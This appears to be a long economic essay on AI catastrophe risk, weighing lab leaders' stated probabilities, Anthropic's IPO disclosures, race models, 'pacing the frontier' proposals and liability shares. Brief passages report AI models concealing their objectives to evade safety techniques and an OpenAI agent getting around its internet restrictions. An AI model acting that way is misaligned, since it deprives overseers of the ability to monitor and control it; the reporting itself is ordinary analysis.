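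### From a stated probability to a personal loss

Estimating what a speaker expects to lose requires an assumption about what share of the bad outcomes would kill them. Amodei gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." If half of those futures would kill him, his estimate implies a 12.5 percent chance of dying. If he is thinking mostly of dictatorship and mass unemployment, the chance could be 2 or 3 percent.

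These estimates also cover AI from every developer. Hubinger's 10 percent includes the risk from systems that OpenAI, Google or a Chinese lab might build, so a single release by Anthropic could add far less risk than that.

The last step is to multiply the probability by the personal loss. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a 10 percent chance of one's own death is an expected loss of $1 million. Each Anthropic founder has shares worth about $23 billion, so a 0.005 percent rise in the share price would more than offset that loss.

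That comparison overstates how reckless self-interested founders would be, because $10 million is the VSL of an average American. Someone with that VSL would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, a painful amount for many families. A billionaire would hardly notice $1,000 and might pay $1 million to avoid the same risk, which implies a VSL of $10 billion. The billionaire's VSL is higher because each dollar is worth less to them and they have a more comfortable life to lose.

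The previous section's assumptions give a rough idea of the difference. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same, a founder who planned to spend the whole $23 billion over 40 years would give up about $18 billion to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate death. A founder who spends only $4 million a year has a VSL of about $1.7 billion, so removing the same risk is worth about $170 million to them. A 1 percent rise in the value of their shares would add more than that, but the gain would do little for someone who never spends it.

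The result depends even more on how much the decision adds to the risk. If a release adds 0.2 percentage points, the founder who plans to spend everything would accept that for about 3 percent more wealth. For an engineer who spends five times the average, the VSL is about $60 million, so avoiding a 10 percent chance of death is worth $6 million to her, which may be more than her equity. But if her resignation would lower the risk by only 1 in 100,000, it would be worth about $600 to her, so she can believe Hubinger's estimate and still have no selfish reason to leave.

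### The marketing explanation

These calculations assume that the speakers mean what they say. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as promoting products as so good that they are bad. Warning that a technology could end the world implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors and engineers, and can make the company giving the warning look like the responsible choice. Hubinger's post appeared ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British minister Darren Jones described a debate that ran from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype," and thought governments should step in either way.

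Leaders of other technology companies have played down fears about AI, which is good evidence that warnings are not a general sales technique. Obsolete reported in late 2024 that Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, Jeff Bezos had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Their statements are weaker evidence about Anthropic, because Nvidia sells chips to every developer and gains nothing by looking more careful than its customers, while a young lab that competes for cautious businesses and idealistic researchers might gain a lot from that reputation.

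The dates of the warnings are harder to explain as marketing. Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* says that researchers with nothing to sell were giving similar warnings years before these companies started. As OpenAI grew, Altman said less about extinction. When he testified to Congress in 2023, the concerns he listed were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. If he had been using extinction to attract investors, he would probably have mentioned it more as he needed more money from them.

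Obsolete suggests that the leaders softened their language because of pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but says they may have changed their minds. Amodei's emphasis has moved back and forth. He published a long essay on AI's benefits in 2024. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted that human institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same essay, he also criticized people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way."

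What people say in private, or against their own interest, is better evidence. An employee at one of the leading labs told Obsolete's author that he had discussed extinction risk in private with basically everyone relevant, and that their concern was usually genuine, but he is one anonymous source who may have an interest in the answer. Coxon's resignation is more convincing because, according to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested. Giving up stock just before a public offering is unlikely to be marketing.

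### Does their conduct contradict their warnings?

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development, released new flagship models and filed to go public within two weeks. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, contrasts the warnings with the releases. Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy earlier that year. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the old policy was meant to make the company either keep a difficult promise or admit breaking it. The new one relies more on case-by-case arguments, which gives the company more room to proceed. A critic whose argument appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF* concludes that Anthropic's real mission is commercial and strategic.

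This conduct is poor evidence that the warnings are insincere. In the previous section's calculation, a rich and selfish leader would accept up to an 18 percent risk of death for a tenfold increase in wealth. Such a person could honestly believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and build the technology anyway. So could an unselfish person who thought someone worse would otherwise build it. The conduct does show that the belief alone is not enough to stop a developer.

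In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the leaders are sincere but thinks they are wrong. He argues that Altman, Amodei and many of their employees are influenced by an ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He does not believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. If he is right, the leaders' stated probabilities still predict their behavior but are weak evidence of the actual danger. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts disaster but also argues that executives' motives cannot settle how dangerous AI is.

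### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is a stricter test than an interview because officers and directors sign the filing and investors can sue if it misleads them. Shortly after Hubinger's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would describe the risk that a company might end civilization. On September 28, Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that a draft of the filing warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

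The published S-1 kept that phrase. It attributes the concern to people "within our organization" and to "other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it downplays the danger considerably. He is right about that passage, because "could pose" fits a one-in-a-million chance as well as Amodei's one in four, and a reader would not learn that the head of alignment science puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent.

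Other passages come closer to Hubinger's view. Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan). It admits that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also says it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict (NDTV Profit).

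Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic says it can give "no assurance" that its own efforts to reduce existential risk will succeed. The company also connects this risk to AI that people do not develop and deploy "responsibly," which on its own could suggest that a careful company avoids most of the danger.

The length of the warnings is weaker evidence of what the leaders believe. Mills reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Lawyers have good reason to include even remote ones, since leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit and mentioning it has almost no downside.

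Securities law requires a company to disclose what could hurt its investors, so a prospectus mainly covers the part of a catastrophe's harm that the company internalizes. Anthropic says that safety incidents "could adversely affect our business" through regulation or damage to its reputation. It also says that an accident with another developer's AI could harm the company, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Outsiders' deaths count as a risk to investors only if they lead to lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) observes that the law required a warning to people buying shares, but that nobody consulted the rest of the public.

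### Compared with outside experts

Experts outside the labs also give high probabilities, but often for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for each of 18 risks. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5 percent. With practical safety measures, they still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

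An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. That sum is five times the cost of the $20 billion accident but less than 1 percent of the cost of the $16 trillion disaster. The panel's 21.5 percent is therefore not confirmation of Amodei's 25 percent, although the numbers are close. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added up, because one event, such as an AI-designed pandemic, could fall into several categories.

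Outside estimates of extinction risk are mostly lower than Hubinger's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a forecasting tournament in which participants gave roughly a 3 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. If the risk were spread evenly over time, that would be about 0.04 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent for Hubinger. The tournament was in 2022, before most of the recent progress, so participants might give higher numbers today. In a larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, the median answer to one version of the question was a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

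Some people outside the labs are at least as worried as the people inside. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction (Axios). Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, gave about 15 percent in 2023 and called this an optimist's answer (If Anyone Builds It).

### Why the builders may be the optimists

When experts disagree this much, the people who build AI are unlikely to be a random sample of them. Suppose five equally well-informed groups consider starting a lab. They put the risk of catastrophe at 2, 4, 8, 12 and 24 percent, and the actual risk is the average, 10 percent. Each group will build if its estimate is below 9.1 percent, the limit for an ordinary shareholder in an earlier example.

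The groups at 2, 4 and 8 percent go ahead. Their average estimate is 4.7 percent, less than half the actual risk. Each believes the risk is acceptable, but none would build if it knew the true figure. They are all honest, and the average of all five groups' estimates was exactly right. The average among those that go ahead is too low because the two groups that overestimated the risk stayed out.

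More potential builders make the problem worse, because at least one of them is more likely to be very optimistic. If any one party can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, which Bostrom and two colleagues have called the unilateralist's curse. To correct for this, the group at 8 percent should raise its estimate if it learns that two equally informed groups declined because they saw more danger, and it might then decline too.

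A similar selection can happen inside a company. If ten of a hundred employees put the risk at 30 percent and the others at 5 percent, the average estimate is 7.5 percent. If those ten resign, it falls to 5 percent, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. Coxon's departure removed one such worried employee. Anthropic's management would have to remember who had left, and why, to avoid treating the remaining staff's confidence as evidence that the risk has fallen.

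The public statements only partly fit this account. Zuckerberg fits it well. In 2016 he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and he now runs a frontier developer. But Amodei and Musk give higher probabilities than most forecasters and are building AI anyway. They may have self-selected for a different kind of optimism, the belief that their own company lowers the total risk. Anthropic's founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers" (Mint). Someone can believe that AI has a 25 percent chance of going very badly and that the chance would be 27 percent without their company. If the chance without it is actually below 25 percent, they are adding risk while believing they reduce it, and nobody could detect this mistake from their stated probability alone.

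### A mistaken belief is different from an externality

A developer may release a dangerous model because it underestimates the risk, because it ignores other people's losses, or both. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and its actual probability is 10 percent, so the expected cost is $100 billion. The developer would bear 5 percent of the loss, and its leaders believe the probability is 2 percent. The table gives the expected cost they count.

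| | Leaders believe 2% | Leaders believe 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears 5% of the loss | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer bears the whole loss | $20 billion | $100 billion |

Full liability alone would raise the cost they count from $1 billion to $20 billion, a fifth of the actual cost. Convincing them of the true risk, perhaps through independent tests of their models, would alone raise it to $5 billion. It would take both to make them count the full $100 billion.

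The deterrent effect of damages after a catastrophe depends on the developer's own beliefs, because leaders who expect no catastrophe expect no lawsuit. A fee charged in advance, such as the one Trout proposes, is based on other people's estimates. A developer that put the risk at 2 percent would still have to pay a fee based on 10 percent if the experts who set the fee chose that figure, and could lower it only by satisfying them. An insurance premium has the same advantage if the insurer judges the risk well.

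If the forecasters' 3 percent is closer to the truth than Amodei's 25 percent, making Anthropic bear the whole loss could instead leave it too cautious. Amodei's stated estimate is already so high that more warnings about the total risk would probably change little. Changing his decisions would require making Anthropic bear more of the loss or convincing him that its work adds to the risk.

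## How competition changes the risk a developer counts as its own

The risk Anthropic's work adds depends partly on what its rivals would do without it. A developer that expects someone else to cause a catastrophe anyway has little reason to count the risk as its own.

### What one lab adds

Suppose five labs each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent. The probability that none of them causes one is 0.95^5, or 77.4 percent, so the total risk is 22.6 percent. If one lab closes and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to 18.5 percent. The closed lab's marginal risk was therefore 4.1 percentage points. This is less than 5 because in some cases another lab would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

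A lab's marginal risk is its own risk multiplied by the chance that no other lab causes a catastrophe, so it falls as the lab's rivals become more dangerous. A lab with a 5 percent risk adds only 2 percentage points to the total if it has four rivals at 20 percent each. If all five labs were at 20 percent, the total risk would be 67 percent. Each lab would count 8 points as its own, for a combined 41 points, and no lab would count the remaining 26.

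The number shrinks much further if rivals replace the lab. When a lab closes, its customers buy from competitors, its researchers take jobs there, and someone else rents its chips. The competitors may take over much of its risk too:

| Part of the closed lab's risk that rivals take over | Marginal risk the lab counts |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 points |
| Half | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 0.4 points |
| All | 0 |

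In the last row, a leader who fears death has no selfish reason to close the lab, because the chance of dying is 22.6 percent either way. Even the most cautious leaders can decide to stay open for this reason. The rich leader in an earlier example, with γ at 2, would accept only a 0.13 percent risk of death for ten times as much wealth. That leader would close a lab with a 5 percent risk if nobody replaced it, but would keep it open if closing it shifted more than about 97 percent of that risk to rivals.

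Replacement also reduces the lab's contribution to society. If competitors would soon sell nearly the same products, the public gains little from the lab staying open, but the lab's owners still gain its whole market value. The argument that "someone else would do it anyway" therefore applies to the lab's benefits as much as to its harms.

If a leading lab closed, its rivals would be unlikely to replace it fully. They would need months to absorb its staff, and they would no longer have its results to copy or its releases pushing them to move faster. Closing the lab might therefore lower the total risk by more than 4.1 points.

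### A race in which safety costs speed

So far we have treated each lab's risk as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models labs that choose how much risk to take to win.

Each of n teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

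Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With five teams, enmity of 1 and µ at 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

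Each of these teams has a one in five chance of winning the race, the same as if all of them chose full safety, but racing lowers its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.08. An agreement on full safety would need enforcement, because a team gains by cutting its own safety a little when the others are fully safe.

In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. The model therefore already includes Barnett's point that a catastrophe would kill the developers too, and the teams still cut safety.

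With µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Knowing more about their own and each other's capabilities usually raises it too. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety to stay ahead of a close second.

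There are exceptions. When capability matters less (µ = 1), publishing everyone's capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent for two teams with enmity of 0.5 that would otherwise know only their own. When capability matters a lot (µ = 4) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

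Frontier labs publish test results with most releases, so the last column probably describes them best. The percentages are still only illustrations, because real labs release many models instead of running one race, a losing lab can also cause a disaster, and some safety work improves the product.

### What a lead is worth

A lab that is far ahead can be more careful. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a race between two teams to Jones's model of growth and extinction. Each team chooses how much AI to use, and each unit raises both consumption and the risk of extinction. The leading team would like to use the amount that is best for society. It can do so if its lead is so large that the other team would rather lose than take the extra risk of overtaking it. Otherwise, it has to use more AI, until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for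 the other team.

In Currie's main example, the losing team gets 30 percent less consumption than the winner, and the leader must be 3.6 units ahead to choose the best amount of AI, which is 40 units. With half that lead, it uses 139 units, and the chance that humanity survives falls from 67 to 25 percent. Trust can reduce the lead needed. If the loser got only 15 percent less, a lead of about 1.6 units would be enough.

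Currie bases the 30 percent loosely on how Japan's income recovered after the Second World War, and the units of lead do not correspond to anything measurable. The model's numbers are therefore less useful than its general implication that a lab is least likely to slow down alone when the race is close.

### The price of falling behind

A commenter replying to Barnett on the forum made the same point about companies, arguing that each lab counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals already create, while a small lead can decide whether it survives. A lab whose models are months out of date may lose money on every sale, while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with very powerful AI. Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google's leaders with it.

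These small increases can add up. Suppose two labs each start with a 1 percent risk, and each is willing to add 1 percentage point per round to get ahead. After five rounds, each lab's risk is 6 percent and neither is ahead, but their combined risk has risen from 2.0 to 11.6 percent. The lab that worries least determines how fast the risk rises, because the others judge their own risk by comparison with that lab's.

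The commenter expected that many leaders who believed they were close to building very powerful AI would want a year or two for safety work if competition allowed it. Few of them would want a permanent ban, because they think AI's benefits outweigh its downsides.

Barnett agreed that competition makes labs take more risk, but doubted that it makes the current pace much faster than would be best for society. He thought most executives want ordinary profits, which they would lose if humanity went extinct. He added that export controls and regulation push the other way by slowing AI down, and that the politicians behind them get the credit while the whole world shares the losses from the delay.

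He then proposed a test. If labs wanted everyone to slow down but competition kept them from slowing down alone, they would lobby for rules that bind all of them and race in the meantime. In May 2025 he knew of no such lobbying.

### The lobbying test in 2026

The test gives a different result for 2026. More than 1,300 employees from every US frontier company signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts both supported the letter. The letter is a request for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown.

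Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12. He called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, in three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

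Acting alone, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that he wanted a legal waiver for cooperation between labs. He thought an extra year or two, the same period the commenter had predicted, could greatly reduce the risk.

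Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right," but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

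On November 30 Amodei proposed a federal law that would let regulators block dangerous models. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

Anthropic already follows a much shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days, it does not use a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. The two rules cover slightly different models, but Amodei wants everyone to wait at least four times as long as Anthropic waits on its own, as Barnett's test would predict for a lab that wants collective restraint.

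Barnett was still right that the disagreement was partly about facts. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable," in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The lobbying shows that some labs would prefer a slower race, but not what pace would be best for everyone else.

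### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's old safety policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this promise in February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*).

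In the five-lab example, the old promise covered the lab's full 5 percent risk. Under the new reasoning, the lab counts only how much pausing would reduce the total risk. That reduction is at most 4.1 percentage points if the other labs don't change their behavior, and close to zero if they replace the lab. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the promise before keeping it became impossible.

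The current policy still contains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will at least match those safeguards. As in Currie's model, the leader slows down when its lead is large enough. But Amodei says the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which commits it to very little.

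Anthropic similarly warns investors in its S-1 that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a long delay could be expensive. Anthropic also warns that an accident at another lab could hurt it, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, so even a selfish company has a reason to want its rivals restrained.

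### What restraint has cost so far

A company risks little by calling for a slowdown if it expects no law to pass. President Trump rejected the idea in September, and Chinese officials dismissed it too. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says a law is more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but notes that Trump could veto it. The companies' actions in the absence of a law are therefore better evidence of what they want than their calls for a slowdown.

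Anthropic has borne the most visible cost of slowing down voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. It has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Six weeks of revenue is about $8 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 0.5 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion value. Anthropic is still selling its existing models, so the delay should cost less than that unless customers leave for a better model.

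Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Hassabis's support for pacing has had no obvious effect on Google's release schedule.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, though six METR researchers who have had employee-like access since mid-October may be able to. Diario TI notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them if they become too expensive.

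OpenAI's restraint is harder to interpret because its pauses followed its own failures. After the two-week pause in August, it stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). A company that cared only about its own business might have done the same. Altman also said that September was an "ill-advised moment to go public," but OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so it gave up little by waiting.

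Critics see a commercial motive in the calls for rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked others to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford the rules. It adds that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

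A slowdown that froze the current order would benefit whichever company was ahead, so lobbying for one doesn't by itself show whether a company wants safety or wants to keep its lead. Some details fit the cartel explanation poorly. Amodei's law would apply to frontier companies but not smaller ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits and that states should be free to set stricter rules. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Musk and Hassabis also supported pacing, although Alberto considers both of their companies to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

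Anthropic's delay and its requests for binding rules suggest that it really would prefer a slower race, provided that its rivals slow down too. There is weaker evidence that OpenAI shares this preference, and very little that Google, xAI or Meta do. None of these companies has shown that it would give up its position at the frontier to lower the total risk.

### A careful lab that displaces a careless one

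Anthropic defends staying in the race by arguing that a careful lab at the front makes the world safer. This can be true, for example if a lab with a 2 percent risk completely replaces one of five labs that each have a 5 percent risk. The total risk then falls from 22.6 to 20.2 percent. The careful lab's marginal risk is minus 2.4 points, so forcing it to close would do harm.

If the new lab joins the other five without displacing any of them, the total rises to 24.2 percent. To lower the total, it must displace about 39 percent of the careless lab's risk, for example by winning that lab's customers and hiring its researchers. That is harder in a growing market, where a new lab can find customers without taking them from anyone.

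The careful lab could also make the others hurry. If it fully replaced one careless lab but its competition raised the risk from each of the remaining four from 5 to 6 percent, the total risk would be 23.5 percent, higher than before it entered. A rise to about 5.7 percent would cancel the benefit. The result depends more on how rivals respond than on how careful the new lab is.

Amodei believes rivals respond to a developer's safety practices by becoming more careful themselves, which he calls a "race to the top." He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. OpenAI gave a better example, because it was public, when it promised to admit evaluators only hours after Anthropic did. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race towards superintelligence,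 and that a lab in second place could set a good example too. He thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate.

Most labs could convince themselves that they lower the total risk by displacing a more dangerous competitor, since each knows its own precautions better than its rivals' and has a strong motive to think well of its own. If five labs each believed they were the safest, at least four would be wrong. A lab that does lower the total risk should be able to say which competitor it displaces and how much more dangerous that competitor is, and let outsiders check both claims.

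## Combining the parts into an estimate

When a lab's release does add to the total risk, the share of the loss that the lab would bear depends on five quantities. The formula is

firm's share = min(E, q × min(D, A) + L) / D

- D is the total harm.
- q is the fraction of the harm for which a court would hold the firm liable.
- A is the most a court could take from the owners.
- L is the value the firm would lose without any lawsuit, for instance because customers leave.
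- E is the firm's whole market value.

The limit E matters if A includes insurance, because money an insurer pays to victims is not a loss to the owners.

In a large disaster, we have to apply the parts of q one at a time. A court that awarded only 30 percent of a $16 trillion loss would still award $4.8 trillion, more than any developer is worth, so the reduction to 30 percent would save the owners nothing. We therefore calculate the award first, cap it at A, and then multiply by the chance of liability.

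### Inputs for three developers

We calculated the results below ourselves unless we name a source. They cover a start-up worth $20 billion, a lab worth $1.5 trillion, and the AI division of a company worth $4 trillion. We assume that a fifth of that company's value, $800 billion, depends on its AI models.

L is mostly guesswork, because no developer has yet caused harm on this scale. For the $20 billion accident, we assume the lab and the division lose 0.5 percent of the value of their AI business, which for Anthropic is about six weeks of revenue. We assume the start-up loses half its value, because the damage is as large as the firm's value. For the $16 trillion disaster, we assume each developer loses four-fifths of the value of its AI business. If a criminal misused the model, we cut all these losses to a quarter, because customers might blame the criminal.

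A is the company's remaining value, because a court can in effect give the company to the victims. The table lists the inputs for harm by a developer's own agents.

| Developer | E | L in the accident | L in the disaster | A in the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 billion | $10 billion | $16 billion | $4 billion |
| Lab | $1.5 trillion | $7.5 billion | $1.2 trillion | $300 billion |
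| Division of a larger company | $4 trillion | $4 billion | $640 billion | $3.36 trillion |

The lab in the disaster loses $1.2 trillion of business, which leaves $300 billion that a court could take. The chance of liability is 70 percent, so the expected payment is $210 billion. The lab's total expected loss is $1.41 trillion, or 8.8 percent of $16 trillion.

### The firm's share in each case

| Developer and cause | $20 billion accident | $16 trillion disaster | Extinction at $14 quadrillion |
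|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, own agents | 85% | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| Start-up, criminal user | 25% | 0.06% | 0.0001% |
| Lab, own agents | 94% | 8.8% | 0.01% |
| Lab, criminal user | 21% | 4.1% | 0.01% |
| Division, own agents | 76% | 19% | 0.03% |
| Division, criminal user | 17% | 5.5% | 0.03% |

The earlier ceilings still apply. The lab internalizes at most 9.4 percent of the harm from the disaster and about 0.01 percent of the harm from an extinction. For the larger company, the ceilings are 25 percent and 0.03 percent.

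In the accident, the cause of the harm affects a developer's share of the cost more than the developer's size does. A developer bears most of the cost if its own agents did the damage, but a quarter or less if a customer committed a crime. Although the start-up bears 85 percent, its victims might be poorly compensated. Its owners would probably lose the company, but the company might have only a few billion dollars in cash to pay victims.

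Lawsuits add little to the lab's share of the harm from a disaster, which would be 7.5 percent without them. They add almost 15 percentage points to the division's share if victims can collect from the parent company. If courts let victims collect only from the AI subsidiary, the division's share falls from 19 to 4.7 percent.

This difference also affects proposals to cap liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends strict but limited liability for AI developers. It argues that a cap would not encourage carelessness, because a firm's solvency limits its liability anyway. That is true of the lab, which could pay no more than $300 billion after the disaster, so a cap at that level would change nothing. But the same cap would reduce the division's share from 19 to 5.3 percent.

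Under the formula's assumptions, extinction makes the owners' shares worthless and leaves no courts. Tan argues that liability could still discourage a release that might cause extinction, because a developer that cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable has to consider the damages it would owe for a survivable one. The developer would then have a financial reason to fix a flaw that could lead to either outcome, but not a flaw that could only lead to extinction.

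### The leader's own limit

The firm's share of the loss from extinction is about 0.01 percent, while the earlier estimate of a rich leader's distortion was a factor of about three. These numbers cannot be added, because the firm's share excludes gains, while the leader's factor compares two levels of acceptable risk and so already includes what the leader and the public would gain.

Combining money and survival means adding up everything a particular person would lose and comparing it with what that person would gain. Suppose the lab can save $1.5 billion, or 0.1 percent of its value, by skipping a precaution, and nobody outside the firm gains. The table shows the highest added risk each party would accept if the harm came from the lab's own agents. As before, each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the founder and the leader.

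| Who decides | Accident | Disaster | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 7.5% | 0.009% | 0.00001% |
| Shareholder who considers only money | 8.0% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| Founder with nearly all their wealth in shares | 8.0% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| Leader without shares | Any | 4.7% | 0.009% |

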